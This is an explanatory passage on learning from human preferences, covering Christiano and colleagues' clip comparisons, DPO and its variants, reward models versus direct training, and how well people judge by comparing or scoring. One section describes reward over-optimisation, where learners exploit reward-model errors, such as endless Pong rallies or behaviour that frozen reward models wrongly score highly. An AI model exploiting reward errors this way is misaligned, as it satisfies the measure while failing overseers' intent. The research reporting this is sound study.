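Most preference-based methods ask the teacher to compare trajectories or segments, because comparing single actions, such as two turns of a steering wheel, requires predicting where each one leads. A teacher comparing two finished drives only has to see how they went, and doesn't need to know how to drive, what the car can do or who will take over after a particular action. But the learner then has to work out which of many steps made one drive better than the other. Short clips are a compromise because they contain fewer steps but can still require some prediction, such as when a clip ends with the car heading for a bend.

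### Ranking a robot's demonstrations

In 2011 Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, designed an early method of this kind with swarms of small robots in mind. A person can hardly show one robot how to behave in a swarm, and simulators of swarms are slow and inaccurate. But a person can often tell which of two behaviours comes closer to the goal. The method works in rounds:

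1. The robot demonstrates a behaviour.
2. The teacher ranks it against the behaviours from earlier rounds. At the very start there are only two, and the teacher picks the better one.
3. The algorithm fits a score that reproduces the ranking.
4. The robot tries out new policies on its own, scores them and chooses one to demonstrate next.

To score a behaviour, the algorithm groups similar combinations of sensor readings and motor commands, records the share of time the robot spends in each group, and gives each group a weight. The score is the weighted sum of these shares. In step 4 the robot also gets a bonus for behaviour unlike anything it has already shown, because the score has no weights for situations the robot has never met.

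In one test, a robot had to cross a maze using infrared sensors with a range of 6 cm, so all places far from a wall looked the same. It tried about 70 policies for each one it demonstrated. On average it reached the target after 39 demonstrations, compared with 140 for a version that had no learned score and needed the teacher to judge every candidate policy. In a second test, where two robots had to explore an arena together, the learned score reduced the number of demonstrations about tenfold.

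The teacher in both tests was a fixed rule, such as preferring the robot that ended closer to the target. The tests ran in a simulator, although the method was meant to work without one. They show that a learned score reduces the number of questions the teacher has to answer, but they did not measure how well people would answer those questions.

### Fitting a reward model to clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that predicts a reward for every step. Three processes run at the same time:

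- The learner acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the predicted rewards.
- The system takes pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the learner's recent behaviour and shows them to a rater.
- Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the answers so far.

The Bradley–Terry model, with the sum of a clip's predicted rewards as its worth, gives the probability P that the rater prefers one clip to another. The reward model trains to minimise

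loss = − the sum over all answers of ln P(preferred clip over the other clip)

If the model scores the preferred clip 1 point higher than the other, P is 73% and the answer adds 0.31 to the loss. If it scores the preferred clip 1 point lower, the answer adds 1.31. When the rater calls two clips equally good, the loss counts the answer as half a preference for each.

Adding up the rewards in this way assumes that raters compare partial returns. To allow for wrong key presses, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the rater answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability then never rises above 95%, so one wrong answer about an obvious pair no longer forces the model to give the two behaviours similar scores.

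The system trained several reward models and asked about the pairs on which their predictions differed most. This disagreement was only a rough guide to which questions were worth asking, and on some tasks choosing pairs this way did worse than choosing them at random.

The researchers first tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the learner and used only to measure its performance. With 700 human answers per task, the learner nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each. In the driving game Enduro, random exploration rarely leads to passing other cars, but raters rewarded any progress towards passing them, so the learner beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score. In Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips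 of that game are confusing. Raters took 3 to 5 seconds per answer, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. The results with human raters come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers answered the questions for two of the robot tasks.

With 1,400 computer-generated answers per task, the robots did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward steps that usually lead to something good. The same confusion of reward with value kept Marklund and colleagues' agent at the halfway point forever, but here it seems to have helped by giving the learner earlier feedback.

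In the best-known result, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. No reward function existed for this, so they compared clips themselves, making 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro car to keep level with the traffic.

Clips worked much better than single frames, which would have needed far more comparisons for the same result. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per answer but less per frame. Making clips shorter than a second or two saved the raters hardly any time.

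Another test replaced the comparisons with the true total reward of each clip. This gave the reward model more information but worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because rewards varied widely in size, which made the exact totals hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced every reward to its sign, neither comparisons nor totals worked consistently better.

### What it costs to have no rewards

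Theory also suggests that learning from comparisons can be nearly as easy as learning from rewards. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves that, for a wide range of preference models, existing reward-based algorithms can learn from preferences with little or no overhead. If the link function is known, the learner can have each new drive compared repeatedly with one fixed drive and convert the share of wins into a difference in reward. With a logistic link function, a drive that wins 73% of the time has a reward about 1 higher than the fixed drive's.

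The "little extra cost" can still include many questions for a person to answer. Measuring the gap of 1 to within about 0.1 would take about 500 independent answers about that one pair. Very large gaps can't be measured this way, because a drive that always wins could be worth 10 more or 109 more than the other.

Wang and colleagues also cover teachers whose preferences don't fit any scale, such as the driver who weighs travel time against scenery and so has no best route. The goal is then a *von Neumann winner*, a policy that wins at least as often as it loses against every other policy. Choosing among the three routes with equal probability qualifies, because against any one route it is equally likely to win, tie or lose. Finding such a policy means solving a two-player game, which is usually harder than maximising a reward.

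### Direct preference optimization

In language models, the behaviour being compared is a whole answer y to a prompt x. The usual method fits a reward model r(x, y) to people's comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before this stage of training, and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the new policy π close to π_ref. This method requires training and running several large models at once, and the reinforcement learning is often unstable.

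Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. The policy that maximises the expression above is

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is impractical. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

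r(x, y) = β ln(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. The rest contains nothing but the probabilities of the two answers. The developer can therefore fit the policy to the comparisons directly, by minimising

loss = −ln F(β ln(π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β ln(π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)))

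for each pair in which the teacher preferred y₁ to y₂, where F is the logistic function. Training makes y₁ more likely relative to y₂, and it makes the biggest changes where the policy's implied rewards are most wrong.

Suppose that at the fork, π_ref takes each lane half the time and the teacher prefers the narrow lane in 73% of comparisons. With β = 1, the loss is lowest when the policy takes the narrow lane 73% of the time. With β = 0.5, which weakens the pull towards π_ref, the loss is lowest when the policy takes it 88% of the time.

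GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time. It preferred those of a model trained with a reward model and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, 57% of the time. DPO also did at least as well on two other tasks. The largest models had 6 billion parameters. Later critics pointed out that the reward model in one of the comparisons may have been poor.

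Li and colleagues' objection about steering angles also applies to DPO. If the teacher has only compared the two lanes, a policy that went over the edge on 90% of runs and split the rest 73 to 27 between the lanes would have the same loss as one that never went over, with the same split. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would penalise the first policy, because the learner tries out its own policy and the penalty rises when it does things that π_ref rarely does. Starting from π_ref helps to keep DPO away from such policies, but its loss doesn't rule them out.

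### Using regret or Q instead

DPO treats an answer as a single decision, but a robot makes a long series of decisions, and two clips of it usually begin in different states. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) extended DPO's idea to this case by assuming that teachers compare clips by segment regret, which Knox and colleagues had found to fit people's preferences better than partial return.

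Their derivation gives the agent a small bonus for acting randomly. Under the best policy for that combined goal, the advantage of each action is

A\*(s, a) = α ln π\*(a | s)

where α is the size of the bonus. This resembles the learning driver who chose actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ), with α in place of 1/β. A segment's regret is minus the sum of its advantages, so the policy's own probabilities are enough to predict the teacher's answer. Suppose that a policy gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the two actions in one clip, and 0.5 and 0.2 to those in another. With α = 1 and no discounting, the products are 0.72 and 0.10, and the predicted chance that the teacher prefers the first clip is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.10), or 88%. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions match the answers.

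This also fixes where zero lies on the score scale. The earlier agent that walked back and forth forever had a learned score of 1.5 for stepping towards the goal. In contrastive preference learning with α = 1, that score would require a probability of about 4.5, but a probability can't exceed 1.

Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. They used 64-step clips and calculated the answers to the comparisons from an expert program's estimates of regret. With one comparison for every two clips, the method beat one with a learned reward on five of the six tasks when both received exact measurements of the scene. With camera images, the two did about equally well on most tasks. The method trained only one network, so it used less than a quarter as many parameters as the learned-reward method and ran 1.6 times as fast.

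The answers in those tests followed the regret model by design. With 100 or 500 real human answers on four walking and hopping datasets, contrastive preference learning won clearly on one dataset and lost clearly on another, where a single person had apparently answered according to rules planned in advance. There were too few human answers to use directly, so Hejna and colleagues first had to train a model to predict them. This model scored whole clips rather than single steps, but it still added a step between the person and the policy.

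Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, kept the assumption that teachers compare partial returns. They removed the reward network by calculating each reward from a learned Q-function:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × the average of V(next state)

In the example where an agent starts 10 steps from its goal, Q is −10 for a step towards the goal and −12 for a step away. Subtracting the value of the next state, −9 or −11, gives a reward of −1 for both steps, which is correct. The algorithm adjusts Q until these implied rewards reproduce the teacher's answers, and it improves the policy as Q changes. Comparisons don't determine which reward counts as zero, so Q could grow without limit, and the training therefore also penalises large rewards. Hejna and Sadigh report that this method did about as well as far more complicated reward models and varied less from run to run. Unlike the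 other two direct methods, it needs a reinforcement learning algorithm to keep V up to date.

### Does the reward model add anything?

Training a reward model on comparisons and then using it to train the policy often gives better language models than training the policy on the comparisons directly. This is surprising because the reward model can't contain more information about the teacher's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and letting the policy generate new answers for it to score doesn't add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigates why the extra step helps.

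They first proved that reinforcement learning on the best-fitting reward model produces the same policy as fitting the policy directly. The proof assumes that the available reward models correspond exactly to the available policies, and that training finds the best one each time.

They then tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. The reward model and the directly trained policy started from the same network and learned from the same human comparisons. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and the worst. In the direct version, DPO trained the policy on the original comparisons. Even with the same optimiser and number of training steps, the two-stage version was clearly better. It could also improve a policy that DPO had already trained on the same human comparisons.

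Several explanations fit the results poorly. If the extra summaries helped by making the policy easier to optimise, nearly tripling the number of posts should have helped too, but it made almost no difference. If the advantage came from training reward models on more varied data, it should have disappeared when all the comparisons used one model's summaries, but it did not.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. In a maze, for example, a reward model can learn from a few routes that the goal is to get out without walking through walls, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn in every square. When the reward is simple and training favours simple reward models, reinforcement learning only has to search the policies that are best for some simple reward, while direct training has to search all policies.

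Two findings support this. Reward models that scored a whole summary predicted unseen human preferences better than ones that added up the policy's log probabilities word by word. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries needs less capacity than writing them. This evidence isn't conclusive, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

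Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show that the answer depends on which model is too limited. With unlimited data:

| | Policy can represent the best behaviour | Policy can't |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | both methods reach the best policy | two-stage training does at least as well |
| Reward model can't | DPO does at least as well | either may win |

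They checked this with a small language model. Two-stage training did better than DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, and worse when they froze most of the reward model's layers. They also suggest that DPO beat PPO in one of Rafailov and colleagues' experiments because the reward model was weak.

Shi and colleagues give another reason to prefer a reward model when data is limited. A reward model only has to score the finished text, whereas a policy that writes one word at a time has to learn how good each word is given everything it might write afterwards. If the true reward depends on k features out of d, and there are n comparisons, the squared error of the reward model can shrink as k ln(d)/n, but DPO's can't shrink faster than d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the first expression is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants.

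The proof covers only two-word answers, and the method that achieves this rate is hard to compute. The practical alternative has a slower proven rate, which doesn't beat DPO's at the sample sizes where the limit on DPO applies. In the paper's experiments, however, ordinary reward models predicted preferences better than DPO as the number of comparisons fell from 9,000 to 1,000.

### When the learner exploits the reward model

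A reward model is most accurate on the kind of behaviour that raters have compared. Reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, so it can lead to *over-optimisation*, where a behaviour scores highly only because the model is wrong about it.

This can happen even when the errors are random. Suppose a car can choose among 100 unfamiliar manoeuvres, each worth 9, and the reward model's estimates of their values have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 11.5 on average. The car will choose that manoeuvre over the narrow lane, which the model correctly values at 10, and it will get 9. With 10,000 manoeuvres, the highest estimate rises to about 12.9, but the chosen manoeuvre is still worth 9. If some unfamiliar manoeuvres lead over the edge, a more thorough search can also find those.

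Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training helps because raters see what the learner has started to do and can correct the reward model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its score under the smaller model kept rising, but its score under the large one rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced this decline.

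The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, though Cohen and colleagues' work on imitators suggests it may not be enough. Removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem, because a policy trained with DPO still implies a reward for every answer. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that their dialogue model got slightly worse late in training and asked whether over-optimisation was the cause. Swamy and colleagues doubt that reward models or policies generalise very well to text unlike their training data.

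### Letting a model answer the questions

In early 2025 Swamy and colleagues wrote that developers of the most capable language models almost always used a reward model and reinforcement learning, not DPO alone. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also learned from their own attempts, but a program can check the answers to many maths and programming problems, so no one needs to compare attempts.

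Where comparisons are still needed, another model can make them. Rafailov and colleagues describe how developers write a rubric for a quality such as harmlessness, and a language model that already follows instructions uses it to compare answers, so people don't have to make each judgement. Anthropic did this in its 2022 work on "constitutional AI". A separate teacher model can also add knowledge that the human comparisons lack, unlike the reward model in Swamy and colleagues' experiment, which learned about preferences only from the same comparisons as the policy.

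Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to evaluate their models, not to train them, and checked its judgements against people's. When they compared DPO's summaries with PPO's best, two people agreed with each other 65% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time. But how often GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries depended on the wording of the question. When asked which summary covered the important points better, it chose DPO's 47% of the time. When the question also mentioned conciseness, it chose DPO's 54% of the time, closer to the 58% among people. With the first wording, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so a model trained on those answers would probably learn to write that way.

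Contrastive preference learning remains in use in robotics, for instance as the basis of *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025). The preferences in robotics can come from an ordinary program. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) combines contrastive preference learning with preferences calculated from a few expert demonstrations. The program measures how far a robot has progressed through the stages of a demonstration, and marks as preferred the clip in which the robot advances further. For clips of equal length in a task where every step carries the same penalty, this gives nearly the same order as segment regret, as long as progress tracks the value of the state.

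Luu and colleagues report better results than ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations, without asking anyone to compare clips. The program gives credit only for passing through the demonstrated stages in the right order. It compares each clip with several demonstrations and uses the best match, so the robot can switch between known ways of doing the task. If the robot found an entirely new way, the program would probably rate it below a clumsy attempt at an old one.

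## Why comparisons suit human raters

A person who watched a robot do a task in an entirely new way could often see that it worked better, even without knowing how to do the task. The usual case for training on people's comparisons starts from this ability:

1. People can often judge behaviour that they couldn't produce.
2. They compare two things more consistently than they score them separately.
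3. A comparison takes little effort.
4. The learner can therefore become better at the task than the person who trains it.

The conclusion that comparisons suit human raters depends mainly on people's ability to recognise better behaviour, because raters who lack it can't train that behaviour however much time they spend. Consistency and low effort affect how much rater time the training takes.

### Judging without doing

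Christiano and colleagues used comparisons of clips to train a one-legged robot to do a backflip, which nobody could have demonstrated for it. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tried a similar method on nine video games, adding recordings of a human player. The agent never saw the game's score. It first learned to imitate the recordings, then trained on both the recordings and a reward model fitted to an annotator's comparisons of its play.

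With about 1,000 comparisons, the agent outscored an agent that only imitated the recordings in seven of the nine games. It also outscored the human player in Pong and Enduro.

These results are weak evidence about human judgement, because in most runs a program made the comparisons by checking which clip earned more points. In separate runs, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning made them instead. Agents trained on the contractors' comparisons did about as well as those trained on the program's in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Enduro every version of the agent beat the human player, but that player played relatively poorly.

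Ibarz and colleagues told the contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The agent then earned reward for heading that way and got stuck repeating it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also penalised the character's death, although dying does not reduce the score. People can judge some games well enough to train a good player, but they find it hard to judge only what has already happened.

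### Comparisons against scores

Developers can turn scores into comparisons but not the reverse. This makes scores the better thing to ask for only if people are as accurate when they score as when they compare.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) tested this with seven tasks on Mechanical Turk. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 100 workers to either compare items or score them. In one task, for example, workers either said which of two people in photographs was older or estimated their ages. The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons and counted the errors.

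| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
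| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The times are medians for the whole task. Taglines and search results have no right answer, so their "errors" are the share of answers on which workers disagreed.

Comparing was faster on all seven tasks and more accurate on six. The accuracy advantage was largest for circles and piano notes, which test the senses, and small for spelling. Comparing was slightly less accurate for taglines, which are probably the closest task to judging a chatbot's writing.

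A short calculation shows when the difference in accuracy matters. Suppose that researchers want to estimate the worth of d items from n answers. If people give scores, each item gets n/d of them, so the average squared error per item is

σ² d/n

where σ is the typical error in one score. The error from comparisons also shrinks in proportion to d/n, but with its own noise level and a factor that depends on how far apart the items are. The choice between the methods therefore doesn't depend on the number of items or answers. Comparisons win if people are sufficiently more accurate when they compare, though the paper's bounds don't fix the exact threshold. When the researchers pooled answers from five workers, comparisons gave a more accurate order on all three tasks they analysed, while scores gave about equally good estimates of the number of spelling mistakes.

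Scores also depend on how each person uses the scale. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes a study that needed eight extra experiments to bring scores from seven sessions onto one scale. Comparisons avoid this problem because a rater who is generous to both options still has to pick one.

Those results come from having some people compare and others score. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), the same 600 people judged ten paintings by giving each one any positive whole number, by giving it stars, and by choosing between every possible pair. They then saw the three resulting rankings and said which best reflected their taste. The ranking from comparisons was the sole favourite of 243 people, and the rest preferred another ranking or called a tie. Comparing every pair also took 45 choices, while the other methods took ten ratings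 each.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had annotators score a language model's answers from 1 to 7 and compare the same answers in pairs. The two methods gave the same result for only about 41% of 500 pairs. In 45%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. They produced opposite winners in only 14%. When both methods produced a winner, they agreed about two times in three. Annotators gave the scores and comparisons independently, so some of the disagreement may be between people rather than between methods.

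Annotators also disagreed with each other when using the same method. A fourth annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Someone who called every pair a tie would get at least 50%. A fourth annotator's scores differed from the mean of the other three by an average of 1.08 points. These measures have no common scale, so they don't show which method is more consistent.

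The apparent advantage of comparisons can also depend on how people judge the results. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. When people compared these picks with an OpenAI model's answers, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, the score-trained model's picks 39.2%, and randomly chosen answers 33.9%. When people scored the answers instead, the comparison-trained model improved on random choice by 4.3 percentage points and the score-trained model by 5. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) found that the evidence of a difference between direct comparisons and scores converted into comparisons was clearest for more subjective tasks, such as judging taglines.

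A score can also convey more information than a comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) have the teacher grade each complete attempt on a multi-level scale. A grade on an eight-level scale can convey up to three bits. They prove that their algorithm's regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the same behaviour always has the same chance of getting each grade. MacGlashan and colleagues' trainers broke this assumption when they scored the same step differently depending on what the dog had done before. Elahi and colleagues tested their method only in simulation.

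When there is a right answer to perceive, people usually judge more accurately by comparing items than by rating them one at a time. The evidence for this is much weaker for matters of taste and for long pieces of text.

### How much work an answer takes

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) measured the effort of teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. Twelve people chose between pairs of simulated movements. In an earlier study, another 12 had corrected a robot by moving its arm by hand. Both groups filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt.

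| Average rating | Choosing between movements | Moving the arm | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Comparing took much less physical effort than pushing a robot around. Merker and colleagues found no evidence that it took more mental work, though groups of 12 are too small to rule this out, and no good evidence that it took less.

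The ratings for comparisons come from sessions in which the robot explained what it was unsure about, such as how far to stay from a person, and asked participants to focus on it. The same participants found comparisons without these explanations more work. The explanations also helped the robot learn the right reward, but one participant didn't know how much weight to give the feature the robot named. In simulations, asking only about the uncertain features eventually limited what the robot learned, because the answers didn't show how to balance those features against the others.

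Comparisons may save little effort when the task is writing, because reading two answers carefully may cost about as much as writing one. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a person to write an example answer and $0.67 to compare two answers, though the estimates come from different projects.

A comparison also gives the learner very little information, at most one bit, and less if the learner could have guessed the answer or the teacher makes mistakes. At the fork, each answer from a teacher who picks the better lane 73% of the time conveys only about 0.16 bits about which lane is better. Ibarz and colleagues put the practical rate at a few hundred bits per hour.

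A demonstration gives the learner a whole trajectory. With three possible actions at each of 100 steps, it can convey up to 100 × log₂ 3, or about 158 bits. It conveys less when the learner could have guessed most of the actions, and some of the information may concern habits that don't affect the result.

### How the learner overtakes the teacher

In the Atari experiments, the recordings mainly helped the agent explore by leading it to the useful parts of the game. An agent trained only on comparisons made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where random play rarely reaches anything worth comparing. In Q\*bert, an agent with recordings and 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no recordings. A fifth of the recordings, usually a single game, was enough to help. Recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

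Comparisons then let the agent improve on what it had copied, because a reward model can give a high score to a move the person never made. The agent practised for 50 million steps, far more than any annotator could play, and the annotator only had to recognise progress. Combining many annotators' answers can produce a reward model that judges better than any single annotator if their mistakes are independent, but the agent learns any mistake they all make.

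The annotators also have to keep answering questions during training, as Christiano and colleagues found in Pong. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and used them to train new agents. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse because they found behaviour that the models wrongly scored highly.

Recordings can also make the agent worse, as they did in Enduro because the human player played poorly. Ibarz and colleagues also tried generating comparisons automatically by assuming that a clip of the human player was always better than a clip of the agent's early play. This helped in the three games that are hardest to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the human player never used the trick of sending the ball behind the wall.

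### How to spend a teacher's hour

In *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (2023), Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues describe demonstrations as informative but mentally demanding, and preferences as easier to give but less informative. Their method builds on a form of imitation in which a program called a discriminator learns to tell the learner's behaviour from the teacher's, while the learner is trained to make the two indistinguishable. Once the learner copies perfectly, the discriminator gives all behaviour the same score, so its scores can't represent preferences. They therefore adjust the scores to account for the learner's current policy and penalise scores that contradict the teacher's preferences.

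*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) instead turns all feedback into rankings. Its method, LEOPARD, ranks good demonstrations above everything the learner does and failed ones below. At the fork, a recording of the teacher in the narrow lane would rank above all the learner's drives, and a recording of a car going over the edge would rank below them. The assumption about good demonstrations becomes false if the learner starts to perform better than the teacher.

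On four simulated tasks, LEOPARD did better than Taranovic and colleagues' method and better than the usual practice of training on demonstrations first and preferences afterwards. No mixture of data was best throughout:

- Good demonstrations alone worked best for landing a spacecraft and for a simulated four-legged walker.
- Good demonstrations with preferences worked best for a simulated two-legged runner.
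- A mixture of preferences, good demonstrations and failed ones worked best for crossing a grid beside a cliff.

Combining good demonstrations with preferences worked consistently well. But these results probably overstate how useful demonstrations are, because the demonstrations came from agents that Brown and colleagues had trained on the true reward. Human players can be much worse, as in Enduro. Brown and colleagues also chose the amount of each kind of data based on how much the learner needed, without measuring how long a person would take to provide it.

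Language model developers face the same choice when they divide a budget between example answers and comparisons. *Balancing the Budget* finds that, at most relative prices, it works better to buy some examples first and then spend more on comparisons. Examples are the better purchase when the budget is small or when they are much cheaper than comparisons. For tasks such as maths, where answers need a style that the model doesn't already use, spending a small part of the budget (less than 10%) on examples first makes later training on comparisons much more effective.

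The exact split of an annotation budget between examples and feedback for reinforcement learning may not matter much. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) finds that a wide range of splits comes within 2% to 10% of the best observed result. The range gets wider for larger models, and developers can find a good split by testing a small model.

Together, these results suggest spending the hour on demonstrations when the learner can't yet do anything worth comparing, the teacher is good at the task, and the learner can copy the teacher. Comparisons are a better use of the time once the learner produces a variety of reasonable attempts, or if the teacher can't do the task well.

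Merker and colleagues' robot learns first from demonstrations, then from comparisons. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee may carefully avoid a laptop but pay little attention to a person nearby. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards its conclusions about the person, and chooses comparisons that will teach it about the person. Averaged over the simulated tests, reward after five questions was 13% higher than with the standard method, which relies on everything the robot inferred from the demonstrations.

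### When the argument fails

Some tasks are easier to do than to judge. In the spelling experiment, workers who compared two paragraphs had to read both closely, and they still got 40% of the answers wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. Correcting a paragraph takes one close reading and would show the learner where the mistakes were, while a comparison shows only which paragraph seemed to have more mistakes.

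People often perform physical skills well without noticing the details of what they do. In Q\*bert, a player covers tiles by hopping on them, and doesn't need to count them to keep hopping onto new ones. The contractors' comparisons of short clips didn't capture whether the agent had covered one tile or two.

Comparisons also fail when the two options are too alike to tell apart. Bansal and colleagues found that when answers were similar in quality, scores and comparisons conflicted more often and annotators disagreed more with each other. *Compare without Despair* (2024) proposes a test for this problem when people evaluate two language models. A rater sees several pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each model, and counts as inconsistent if they prefer one model in some pairs and the other in others. Even a careful rater may be inconsistent, because the models' answers may overlap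 in quality.

Suppose two ways of taking a bend differ in worth by 0.1. A teacher who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the better one 52.5% of the time, so each answer conveys about 0.002 bits, and the learner needs more than 500 answers to gain one bit. This problem gets worse as the learner improves, because its attempts become more alike.

Longer clips make small differences easier to see. A difference of 0.1 between two drives hardly matters at one bend, but repeated over 100 bends it adds up to 10, and the teacher would then almost always pick the better drive.

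## What a ranking leaves out

A small difference between two drives becomes easy to see over a hundred bends. But however many bends the drives cover, the learner can't tell from the teacher's rankings how much worse it is to go over the edge than to take the slower lane, even if the teacher knows everything relevant and answers every question truthfully.

### How bad is the edge?

Suppose that the learner falls off the narrow lane on 5% of its runs and never falls off the wide one. With the teacher's values of 10, 9 and −100, its expected return in the narrow lane is

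0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5

so it should take the wide lane, which is worth 9. If going over the edge were worth −5 instead, the expected return would be

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−5) = 9.25

and the learner should take the narrow lane. The teacher's ranking is narrow, wide, edge in both cases. Comparing finished drives doesn't help either, because the narrow lane wins whenever the car stays on the road. That is 95% of the time, whatever the edge is worth.

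The teacher could rank the two lanes for this learner, but would have to know about the 5% risk and weigh it correctly. That ranking would also go out of date, because with the edge at −100, the narrow lane becomes the better choice once the risk falls below 1 in 110. A learner with the numbers could work this out itself.

Developers of language models have a similar problem, because a model can't improve on every prompt at once. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 examples while they trained a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but the loss rose on 27% of the examples. Training improved some answers at the expense of others, without any information about which mattered more.

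No algorithm can always find the best model from comparisons of answers alone. Suppose one model is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a prompt about style. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, but one cares more about medicine and the other cares more about style. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm has to give both developers the same model, which is the wrong model for one of them.

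### What a teacher's mistakes reveal

A teacher who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often the teacher prefers the worse of two options shows how much worse it is, while a perfect teacher's answers show only which option is better. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited answers with this kind of noise leave less doubt about the reward than unlimited perfect answers.

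However, the noise is only useful for measuring gaps of a suitable size. The last column of the table shows all the teacher's values divided by 110, which describes a much less reliable teacher with the same priorities.

| Comparison | Gap | Teacher picks the better option | The same, with values divided by 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow over wide | 1 | 73% | 50.2% |
| Wide over edge, if the edge is worth −5 | 14 | 99.9999% | 53.2% |
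| Wide over edge, if the edge is worth −100 | 109 | 100% | 73% |

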